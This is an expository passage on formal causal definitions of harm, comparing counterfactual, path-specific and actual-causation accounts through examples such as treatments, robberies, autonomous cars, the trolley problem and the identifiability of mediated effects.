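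Two new treatments, A and B, can illustrate the argument for the third theorem. Half of patients survive with A, half with B and half with no treatment. Whether a patient survives with B is independent of whether they would survive untreated, so B has a harm of 0.25. In one population, A has no effect on anybody, so its harm is zero. In another, A kills everyone who would have survived and saves everyone who would have died, so its harm is 0.5. A is therefore less harmful than B in the first population and more harmful in the second. But the survival rates are the same in both populations, so a factual objective ranks A and B the same way in both and permits an agent to make the more harmful choice in at least one.

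The proof also restricts the agent to two options. This matters because an objective that rewarded only the default action would be factual, and if the default were available, it would never be strictly harmful, since the default causes no harm compared with itself. An agent with this objective would be useless, but the example shows that the theorem is about agents that have to choose among other actions.

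Richens and colleagues say that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed" to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. They prove that such a change exists, but not that it is likely or that the resulting harm would be large. The theorems are also about agents that maximise their objectives perfectly, and the researchers did not test the theorems on trained systems, which may behave differently.

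A counterfactual objective also does not protect anyone by itself. The first theorem assumes that the agent knows the correct causal model, including after the change. An agent that learned its model only from survival rates could not distinguish the two populations above, whatever its objective. Richens and colleagues suggest penalising an upper bound on the harm in such cases.

### A dose of aripiprazole

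One example applies the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. A statistical model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials relates the daily dose to the improvement in patients' symptoms, which is used as the utility. The default is a dose of zero.

The average improvement is largest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose reduces the expected harm by 90 percent and the average improvement by only 2 percent. Halving the harm reduces the improvement by 0.2 percent.

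These ratios look impressive partly because there was so little harm to begin with. Using the paper's parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Reducing harm by 90 percent therefore means giving up about 0.2 points of average improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm. An agent would make that trade only if λ were above roughly 45. Richens and colleagues argue that large values are justified because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

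The study also defines harm narrowly, counting only patients whose symptoms would have improved more without the drug and leaving out side effects. The amount of harm depends on treating the random variation in the fitted curve as differences between patients. The study shows how to calculate a trade-off between benefit and harm, but it is not a good basis for choosing a dose.

In a modified version of the model, a factual objective fails after a change. Untreated patients' symptoms vary widely, and higher doses reduce the variation. An agent that penalises variance then chooses a dose that is worse on average, and more harmful, than the one with the largest average improvement.

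### Compared with which action?

Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happier. If we compare her inaction with giving him the clubs, she counts as having harmed him, but most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

Richens and colleagues solve this by measuring harm against a default action. Alice had no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is not giving him the clubs. Alice did just that, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be handing them over, and keeping them would harm him.

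The same approach gives different answers about patients who die in the two-treatment example:

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as the guidelines required | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as the guidelines required | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although the guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
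| A bystander with no duty of care did nothing | No treatment | 0 |

Inaction is the natural default for asking what a drug does to people, but a poor one for judging a doctor, because it implies that neglecting a patient never harms them. If the default is usual practice, neglect can count as harm, but any harm that is part of usual practice is missed, as in the third row. A default based on duty fits the golf-club case, but it requires us to know what people owe one another before we can say who harmed whom. The reasoning is therefore circular if a court uses harm to decide whether somebody breached a duty.

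*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example of how such a dispute could arise over an AI agent. Bob is the driver of an autonomous car that is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. He is entitled to 10 seconds' warning before he has to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, but much less severely than a collision would have. Steering into the fence did not harm Bob compared with doing nothing. But Bob claims that he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped injury if his car had alerted him. If he is right, steering into the fence harmed him compared with alerting him.

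Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question. They point out that "Was the treatment effective?" also has no answer until someone specifies what to compare it with. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes the related position that a situation raises particular questions about a person's interests, and only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. This seems right about the meaning of "harm", but it is less helpful to a designer, who has to put one default into an agent's objective and whose company may gain from a convenient choice.

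### Whose utility counts?

In the formula, U is the utility of the person affected, whom Richens and colleagues call the user. The agent may be pursuing a different goal. In the recommender example, the company wants clicks, so we can't use them to tell whether a sensational article harms the reader. For that, we need a second utility function that describes what is good for the reader.

The comparison alone does not supply a utility function. Philosophers have valued the counterfactual comparative account partly because it seems compatible with any theory of well-being, but De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that this neutrality is an illusion. In the aripiprazole study, adding side effects to the utility function could change both the harm and the recommended dose.

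The formula also covers only one person at a time. If an agent moves $100 from Alice to Bob and we add their utilities before applying the formula, the total may not change, in which case the calculated harm is zero. Calculating the harm to each of them separately shows that Alice lost $100. Separate calculations are therefore better for an agent that affects many people, although someone still has to decide how to combine the results.

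### Should harm weigh more than a missed benefit?

Medical ethics has a principle that the duty not to harm patients comes before the duty to benefit them. A positive λ gives an agent a milder version of this priority. This is hard to object to when it only breaks ties. It is harder to defend when the agent gives up lives to avoid harm, as with the improved treatment 2. Before anyone knows which patients are robust or allergic, every patient has a reason to prefer the treatment with 85 percent survival.

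*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) makes this objection with two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, so anyone forced to choose would take the second. If the first gun is the default and the two guns' outcomes are independent, choosing the second has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving someone who would have died with the first, and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing someone who would have lived. An agent that counts harm more than 1.2 times as much as benefit (λ above 0.2) therefore picks the more dangerous gun.

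Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating the spin of the cylinder as part of each option, so that the agent compares a 6/7 chance of survival with a 5/6 chance and chooses the safer gun. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) respond that there is more than one way to extend a utility function from outcomes to probabilities, and that the choice of gun can depend on which extension is used.

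They also defend unequal weights with an example that has the same numbers. A judge can release someone before trial or impose cash bail. About 83 percent of people would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86 percent would if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14 percent of people and causes it for 12 percent. A judge might reasonably choose release, believing that harm the state causes by coercion matters more than crime it fails to prevent.

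These cases seem to differ partly because an allergic patient has a stable trait that makes treatment 2 deadly for them in particular, while no such trait makes one gun worse for a particular person. Nobody therefore has a special complaint against the safer gun.

Another worry is that unequal weights make an agent irrational. Preferences amount to maximising some expected utility only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. One of these, transitivity, rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences about harm can satisfy all four, provided that they cover what would have happened as well as what did. Violations can appear when someone describes the same preferences using only actual outcomes. The proof shows that unequal weights can be coherent, but it is not a reason to adopt them.

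*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs a circle of this kind from three options for treating tuberculosis. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive drug resistance, multiple drug resistance, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

- With no treatment, 1/6 of patients die and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half develop extensive resistance and half recover with side effects.
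- With weak antibiotics, 5/6 develop multiple resistance and 1/6 recover without side effects.

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with none than with weak ones. An agent that always switched to the option less likely to harm the patient could therefore go from no antibiotics to strong ones, then to weak ones, then back to none.

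The circle arises because this comparison counts how many patients lose, but not how much they lose. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss. With a fixed default, harm-penalised utility gives each option a single score, so the ranking cannot form a circle. Even if the default is whatever the patient is taking now, an agent with a positive λ switches only when benefit exceeds harm. Every switch then raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never return to its starting point.

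Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful only if it has lower expected utility than standard care. This rule also avoids circles, but it cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

### Other objections to the comparison

Some philosophers think the concept of harm cannot be repaired. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with less problematic concepts. Richens and colleagues reply that many puzzling cases come from ambiguous questions. Once someone specifies the default, the utility function and which effects count, the formula gives an answer, and different answers to different questions do not conflict. In practice this may be close to Bradley's proposal, since it replaces one concept with several more precise ones.

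*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) discusses five objections to the account. One is that the account cannot explain how we could harm somebody while benefiting them, as when a surgeon saves a patient's life but leaves her in pain. A defender can answer that the account is about overall harm, and that the surgery harmed her in one respect but not on balance. An agent's designer could represent this by giving pain and survival separate utilities.

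Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is another difficulty for this account. A policy that uses up natural resources may also change who meets whom, and so which people are born. Those born later may have hard lives that are still worth living, and without the policy they would not have existed. The policy therefore doesn't seem to harm them under this account. Defenders can accept this and argue that the policy is wrong for another reason. The formula doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires a utility for the same person under the default action.

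Elizabeth Harman's more radical account drops the comparison. It holds that we harm people by causing them pain, disability, death or another bad condition, even if they would have been no better off otherwise. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich and so not in a bad condition. They add that deciding whether an action caused a bad condition usually requires a counterfactual comparison anyway.

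Beckers and colleagues also define harm by comparing outcomes, but they include a default level of utility. An action harms someone if it causes their utility to fall below this level and another action would have led to a better outcome. To decide whether the action is a cause, they may hold some other events fixed as they actually happened. They consider it a strength of the definition that people can disagree about the default level. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by euthanasia may be disagreeing about which level is appropriate.

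Richens and colleagues object that this definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The simple comparison more plausibly implies that he did not, since the soldier would have died either way.

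But that comparison also gives a harm of zero for some people who seem to have caused harm. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have taken the same things, Bob is no worse off than he would have been otherwise, so the harm Alice caused is zero unless we count only the effects along selected causal paths.

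## Direct harm and indirect harm

When Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, her robbery pre-empts Eve's, meaning that it brings about a loss that would have happened anyway. Let A = 1 if Alice takes Bob's golf clubs, E = 1 if Eve takes them, and B = 1 if Bob still has them at the end. Eve acts only if Alice does not, and Bob keeps his clubs only if neither robs him:

E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

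Bob's utility is B. Alice robs him, so A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. The default action is not robbing him. If we set A to 0 and let everything else follow, Eve robs Bob, B is still 0 and the harm is 0. If we set A to 0 but hold E at its actual value of 0, Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1.

An AI agent penalised only for the first kind of harm would have no reason to refrain from a theft that it expected somebody else to commit if it didn't. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone deciding whether to bomb a camp, which might belong to refugees or to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

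### Path-specific harm

Richens and colleagues handle such cases with path-specific harm, which is counterfactual harm computed along a chosen set of causal paths. The calculation follows Pearl's two-run procedure for path-specific effects, but the first run is what actually happened and the second uses the default action. A variable therefore receives its parent's actual value along any arrow outside the chosen paths. As before, the calculation uses the evidence to update the noise terms and counts only losses.

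With g for the selected paths and Y_g(a₀) for the outcome of the second run, the formula is

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_g(a₀) = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Path-specific harm uses actual values for the unselected arrows, which matters in the robbery. Eve actually did nothing, so path-specific harm keeps her doing nothing. A natural direct effect would instead have her rob Bob, as she does by default, so he would lose his clubs whatever Alice did and the effect would be zero.

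If we select only the arrow from Alice's action to Bob's clubs, the direct harm is 1. To find the indirect harm, we select only the path through Eve, leaving Alice's robbery in place and letting Eve act as if it had not happened. Bob is then robbed twice and is no better off, so the indirect harm is 0. The indirect benefit is also 0. The parts don't add up to the total harm of 0 because each robbery makes the other redundant.

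Other harms are entirely indirect. Suppose an AI assistant gives a burglar the code to Bob's alarm, and the burglar, who could not have got in without it, takes the clubs. If we hold the burglary fixed, withholding the code would not have helped Bob, so the direct harm is 0. The indirect and total harms are both 1.

### Two cases with the same equations

In a further pair of cases, which Richens and colleagues take from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, an action prevents something worse:

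- Bob has $2 and two thieves are following him. Alice steals $1. Eve was going to steal $2 but can't do so once somebody else has robbed him.
- Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to intervene and has no clear shot at Eve. She shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

Let A = 1 if Alice robs or shoots Bob, and E = 1 if Eve carries out her plan. Bob's outcome Y is 2 if he is left alone, 1 after Alice's action and 0 after Eve's. The equations are the same for the theft and the shooting:

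E = 1 − A

Y = A + 2 × (1 − A) × (1 − E)

| | A | E | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve responds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve behaves as she actually did | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In both cases the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1 and the total harm is 0. Alice's action also has a total benefit of 1. Yet it seems that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

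Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm is what matters for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to affect what Eve would do. Using total harm in both cases would excuse the thief, while using direct harm in both would condemn the shooter. The two cases have the same graph and functions, so which harm matters morally can't be determined from those alone.

Adding Alice's own utility to the diagram could distinguish the cases. The thief wants the dollar, while the shooter wants Bob to escape torture. These goals count as intentions under the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, because the thief would not steal if the dollar were already hers, and the shooter would not fire if Bob were already safe.

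Swapping the motives seems to swap the judgments. Suppose a passer-by takes $1 from Bob only to alert him before Eve can take $2, while the shooter is a hired killer who neither knows nor cares about the torture. Bob's outcomes are the same as before, but the person who took the dollar now seems innocent. This suggests that the choice between direct and total harm partly reflects what we think of Alice. One could instead hold that Alice's motives affect only how much she is to blame, not how well Bob fares.

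### A definition based on actual causation

Beckers and colleagues don't ask anyone to choose paths. Their definition starts from actual causation, the question of which particular event caused which. It is also contrastive, so it asks whether one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. Action x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: x and o both happened.
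- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing x to x′ while holding those variables at their actual values would have led to o′.
- AC3: x contains nothing superfluous. This matters only if the proposed cause combines several events.

The definition of harm adds a default utility d, the level below which an outcome can count as harmful. Action x harms a person if

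- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d; and
- H2: for some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ that is better for the person, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

It strictly harms the person if, in addition,

- H3: switching to x′ with nothing held fixed would not have left the person worse off than they actually are.

In the robbery, if we hold Eve's inaction fixed and change Alice's action, Bob keeps his clubs. If the default is that he has them, Alice harmed him. She also strictly harmed him, because he would have been equally badly off without her, not worse off.

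The autonomous car that steers into the safety fence illustrates the role of H3. Let the driver's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car ahead, with a default of 1. H1 holds because the car hit the fence. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, the driver would have been unhurt had it not steered, so H2 also holds and the car harmed him. H3 fails because, with nothing held fixed, not steering would have led to the worse crash. The harm is therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

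If the driver is right that an alert would have let him avoid both collisions, the model needs to include alerting him as a third action. That action would have led to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, so H3 holds for it and the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which actions were available, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

The contrast keeps some actions from being wrongly counted as harm. Barney has a painful disease and takes only pill A, which partly cures him. Taking both pills A and B would have cured him completely, but if he had not taken A, he would have taken only B, which does nothing by itself. Under H2, taking A does not harm him, because no alternative to taking A leads to a better outcome, whether or not we hold B fixed. It would count as harm if harm meant causing an outcome worse than a full cure.

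Whether an action counts as harm also depends largely on the default utility. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is to tip, as in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues also discuss Betty, whose arm breaks as Veronica pulls her out of a river. Veronica harmed her if a rescue without injury was possible and the default is an unbroken arm. But they find it defensible to set the default at drowning, since survival is presumably all that matters to Betty then.

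The same approach would distinguish the theft from the shooting. If the default for a man in a marketplace is that he keeps his $2, the thief harmed him. If the default for Eve's captive is death by torture, a painless death is better than that, so the shooter did not harm him. These defaults give the verdicts most people seem to want, but only because somebody chose them to fit those verdicts.

### How much harm?

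Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turned this definition into a number. If x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u is the person's utility. The harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives and outcomes that satisfy the definition of causation. The minimum means that nobody has to do better than the default, or better than was possible. In their example, the default tip on a $100 meal is $20, with a utility of 0.2. A diner who has only $5 and leaves $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have left $20.

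The formula gives different results from those of Richens and colleagues for the two treatments with the same survival rate. Treatment 2 harms the 20 percent of patients it kills. Half of them would have died without treatment, but treatment 2 still caused their deaths because it killed them before the disease could. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients, because 20 percent die after receiving it and 80 percent of those would have survived with treatment 2. By the same method, giving no treatment harms 46 percent, because half of patients die and 92 percent of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

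| | Counterfactual harm, with no treatment as default | Harm by actual causation, with a cure as default |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the first column because it counts withholding treatment as harmless, and so as preferable to treatment 2. This is a good objection to an agent that only minimises that kind of harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from utility. Withholding treatment then scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent withholds treatment only if λ is above 3.

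The 16 percent figure also depends on which variables the graph includes. It leaves out patients who would have died with either treatment, because Beckers and colleagues find no event that would save them if held fixed. Suppose that treatment 2 clears the disease in everybody but kills allergic patients through a separate reaction, which has its own variable in the graph. Patients on treatment 1 did not have that reaction. If we hold its absence fixed and switch them to treatment 2, they survive. Treatment 1 then harms 20 percent, the same as treatment 2.

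The obvious way to extend a measure of harm from one patient to a population is to average each person's harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and add up the results. Beckers and colleagues think this often conflicts with people's judgments and offer two adjustments. One replaces the probability of each harm with a different weight, because people ignore some small risks and exaggerate others. The other adds a penalty if the average harm to a specified group, which may be a single person, exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount.

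In their example of weighting, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit, with one fatal accident per million trips, or at 80 percent of the limit, with half as many. The slower speed has higher expected utility and lower expected harm, but most people want the faster one. Giving the risk of death a weight of zero reproduces that preference. It seems wrong for a manufacturer to use this weight, because over two billion trips the faster cars would kill about 1,000 more people, and those deaths still matter even if each passenger ignored a small risk.

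### Counterexamples and replies

Richens and colleagues argue that the definition is too permissive because AC2 allows any variables to be held fixed. In one of their counterexamples, a soldier drowns while an officer stays on the bank. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue, so H3 does not rule out harm, and the definition even counts the officer's inaction as strict harm.

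In another counterexample, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob and would have been deterred if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than the utility of being robbed. But Alice's gift would have prevented the robbery, so the definition implies that Alice harmed Bob too.

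The definition can also miss harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. If the default is having $1, Bob ends up at the default and H1 fails, so under this definition Alice did not harm him. Path-specific harm holds Eve's gift fixed. Without the theft, Bob would have had $1 + K, so the direct harm is $K. The default-based definition could give this result only if the default were at least $1 + K, which would mean that Bob was entitled to more money the more Alice stole.

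The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, which was under review in 2026, does not discuss these three cases, but some repairs seem possible. The default could depend on whose action is being examined, so that Bob can expect Eve not to rob him but cannot expect a gift from Alice. The soldier could likewise expect only what his officer was able to achieve. The default utility would then be close to the utility of a default action, which Beckers and colleagues accept as one possible choice. For the refunded theft, the model could include Bob's wealth before Eve's gift as a separate outcome.

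Beckers and colleagues object in turn that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose. In the soldier case, for example, if we block only the path through the sharpshooter who would have fired during a rescue, path-specific harm also implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues reject that calculation because it is intuitively not the harm we are interested in. Their method can therefore represent the right answer, but they rely on intuition to pick it out.

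In response to the general objection, they argue that researchers who estimate path-specific effects also have to specify a baseline and a set of paths, and nobody regards this as a defect of those effects. That is a fair reply for a researcher with a clearly stated question, but it is less reassuring in a liability dispute, where each side would prefer different paths.

The definition based on actual causation is also harder to apply, because one may have to search through every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues prove that this is intractable in the worst case, where it probably takes time exponential in the number of variables, but they expect most real cases to involve few variables or a lot of symmetry. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, which nobody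 can search one by one.

### One verdict or several?

The two theories largely perform the same calculation, and differ in who decides what to hold fixed. For Beckers and colleagues, an action is harmful if there is any choice of fixed events that reveals a better outcome, provided the actual one is below the default. For Richens and colleagues, the judge selects the paths and gets an answer for that selection. The following table applies both to the cases above, with doing what the agent should or normally would do as the default action:

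| Case | Total harm | Direct harm | Harm by actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | Yes, strict |
| Alice steals $1 and prevents a theft of $2 | 0 | 1 | Yes, not strict |
| Alice shoots Bob to prevent torture | 0 | 1 | Not strict, or none with a low default |
| The officer does not attempt a rescue | 0 | 0 | Yes, strict |
| Alice keeps her own golf clubs | 0 | 0 | Yes |
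| Alice steals $K, which Eve replaces | 0 | $K | No |

No column matches intuition in every row. The last column also contains more than one kind of verdict, because harm and strict harm can differ and both depend on the default. Beckers and colleagues do not expect a unique correct model, so their definition can give more than one verdict on the same case.

Newer work has not converged on one definition. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions. The action that is better on average harms the individuals for whom it is worse than the other, and the harm rate is their share of the population. This definition compares total outcomes, so it would miss Alice's robbery. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses both a causal and a counterfactual account of harm, and defines both relative to an AI agent's internal model. Its causal measure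 is based on what another decision would have led to in cases where a baseline decision turned out well. Unlike AC2, this measure does not hold other events fixed, so it cannot detect pre-emption either. Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice had left him alone, so the baseline never turns out well.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer an expected-utility rule, which gives a single answer once someone has chosen the utilities and the standard of care. But it is a rule for choosing treatments, and when applied to the robbery, it implies that robbing Bob is no worse for him than leaving him to Eve.

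Researchers also disagree about how to define actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal mathematical definition as elusive and notes that some researchers have stopped looking for one and argue for several. If they are right, a definition of harm based on actual causation can give different verdicts on the same case, depending on which definition of causation it uses.

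Reporting several harms seems better for describing what happened. Alice took Bob's clubs, but he would have lost them anyway, and a single number would leave out one of these facts. A court or a designer still has to act on one rule, and should choose which paths to count before seeing the case, so that nobody can pick them to suit the result. Richens and colleagues come close to such a rule when they suggest finding an action's intrinsic harm by leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions. This works for the robbery and the theft, but it counts the assistant that gave a burglar the alarm code as harmless, so it cannot be the only test for systems that mostly affect the world through what people do with their answers.

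### Is direct harm worse?

People may still regard direct harm as worse than indirect harm of the same size. Richens and colleagues cite a 2007 psychology paper by Waldmann and Dieterich for the finding that people attribute harm more readily to an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect. This is weak support for a moral rule, because the finding concerns what people say about harm and because a side effect is not the same as an indirect effect.

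The trolley problem, a pair of cases in moral philosophy, shows the difference between direct and indirect harm. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People commonly accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man.

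Direct and total harm don't explain this. If the default is doing nothing, the person who dies suffers a total harm of 1 in both versions, because nobody else would have killed them. Excluding paths that run through other agents' actions doesn't change the result, since there are none. Whether either death counts as "direct" in the narrower sense of a single arrow depends on whether the modeller includes a variable for the trolley's position. The difference is that in one version the man's body stops the trolley, so hitting him is a means of saving the five, whereas in the other the death on the side track is a side effect.

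A default utility does not explain the difference between turning the trolley and pushing the man either. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. If the default is that everyone stays in their current health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five people on the track are healthy until the trolley arrives. If their default is to stay alive, doing nothing harms five people, while turning the trolley or pushing the man harms one. Minimising total harm would then favour both actions, and an extra penalty for concentrating harm on one person would apply equally to both.

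Treating direct harm as worse than indirect harm could also be dangerous in an agent's objective. Suppose the designers of the autonomous car subtract λ times the direct harm from the driver's utility, with doing nothing as the default. Steering into the fence has a utility of 0.5 and a direct harm of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5λ. Doing nothing scores 0, because its utility is 0 and the default action causes no harm compared with itself. If λ is above 1, the car drives straight into the stationary vehicle and injures its own driver more severely than the fence would have. With a penalty on total harm instead, steering scores 0.5 for any λ, so the car steers into the fence.

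## What experiments and data can reveal about indirect effects and harm

To penalise an autonomous car for harming its driver, designers need to know how the driver would have fared if the car had acted differently. In the examples so far, the functions and noise terms supplied the answer. In practice designers have data from experiments or past use, and a quantity is useful to them only if it is identifiable, meaning that they can compute it from the available data and the assumptions they state. Some effects demand much more than others:

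| Quantity | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Total effect | An experiment that randomises the action |
| Controlled direct effect | An experiment that randomises the action and the mediator |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | The same experiments, plus an assumption about how the mediator under one action relates to the outcome under the other |
| Some path-specific effects | The mediator's values under both actions for the same person |
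| Counterfactual harm | The outcomes under both actions for the same person |

To measure a controlled direct effect by experiment, a company would have to set each user's taste as well as the article, which may be impractical, but it would need to test each user only once. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) gives two main conditions under which the company can still estimate this effect from records of past use alone. After the company adjusts for the recorded facts about users, there must be no hidden factor that influences both the article and the clicks, and none that influences both the taste and the clicks.

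### Natural effects and other worlds

The natural direct effect involves showing someone the sensational article while their taste stays as the default article would have left it. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out in 1992 that measuring this would require testing the same people twice. In the drug example, finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated requires treating that patient, who then no longer belongs in the untreated group.

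Pearl gets round this by assuming that, among users who are alike in certain background respects, the clicks a user would produce after article a₁ with taste m are independent of the taste the same user would have after a₀. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it relates what a person does in one world to what the same person is like in another. No experiment can check the assumption, but it holds whenever the noise terms are independent, which is why the mediation formula gave 0.16 for the recommender.

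The assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose that each user clicks at most once, and that the company has randomised both article and taste and found exactly the click rates in the original table. After the default article, 20 percent of users have a taste for sensational articles. If all users had that taste, 70 percent would click on the sensational article, so the 20 percent who have it after the default article might all click or all ignore it. If no users had the taste, 20 percent would click, and they might all be among the other 80 percent of users or all be outside that group. The quantity that the formula gives as 0.30 could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.40, and the natural direct effect anything from −0.14 to 0.26. Only an unusual population would reach either end of these ranges, but the experiment does not rule one out.

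Robins and colleagues developed a theory of mediation that avoids cross-world counterfactuals and makes claims that future trials can test. In the drug example, the manufacturer could make the headache-free version and give it to new patients. Such a trial is more convincing than an untestable assumption, but someone has to make the modified drug without changing anything else about it. It is hard to imagine doing the same with the sensational article, because the new version would have to be just as sensational but have no effect on anybody's taste.

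### The recanting witness

In larger graphs, independent noise terms may not be enough. To isolate the path A → M → V → Y in the recommender with a variable V for visits, the calculation used the new taste to work out visits and the default taste to work out clicks. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness in court who changes his story. A variable R other than the action is a recanting witness if

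- a selected path leads from the action to R;
- a selected path leads from R to the outcome; and
- another path, which is not selected, also leads from R to the outcome.

If the graph contains such a variable, no set of experiments identifies the path-specific effect, but experiments do identify it if there is no such variable and the noise terms are independent. Steen and Vansteelandt explain the rule this way: each arrow can carry only one value of the action. For a natural direct effect, the arrow into taste carries a₀ and the arrow into clicks carries a₁, so there is no conflict. For A → M → V → Y, the arrow A → M would have to carry both values.

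Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything in the graph except the headaches affects survival directly. A researcher can identify the effect of AZT with the arrow from painkillers to survival blocked, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival instead makes the effect unidentifiable, because pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, is a recanting witness.

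Their proof uses two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on the effect. Recast for the recommender, it needs only the arrows A → M, M → V, M → Y and V → Y. Users visit the site again if they have a taste for sensational articles. They certainly click if they visit or have the taste, and otherwise click half the time. Two populations differ in how the articles affect taste:

| Taste after default article | Taste after sensational article | Population 1 | Population 2 |
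|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/3 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, a third of users have the taste after the default article and two thirds have it after the sensational one. Everything downstream of taste is also the same, so any experiment that sets the article, the taste, the visits or any combination of them gives the same results in both populations. The click rate is 2/3 with the default article and 5/6 with the sensational one, so the total effect is 1/6.

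For the path A → M → V → Y, visits depend on the taste a user would have after the sensational article, while clicks also depend directly on the taste the user would have after the default one. A user is certain to click if either article would produce the taste. This is true of everyone in population 1, so the click rate is 1 and the path-specific effect is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. In population 2 it is true of two thirds of users, the click rate is 5/6 and the effect is 1/6. To tell the two populations apart, the company would have to know what taste each user would have after each article, but it can observe only one of these tastes per user.

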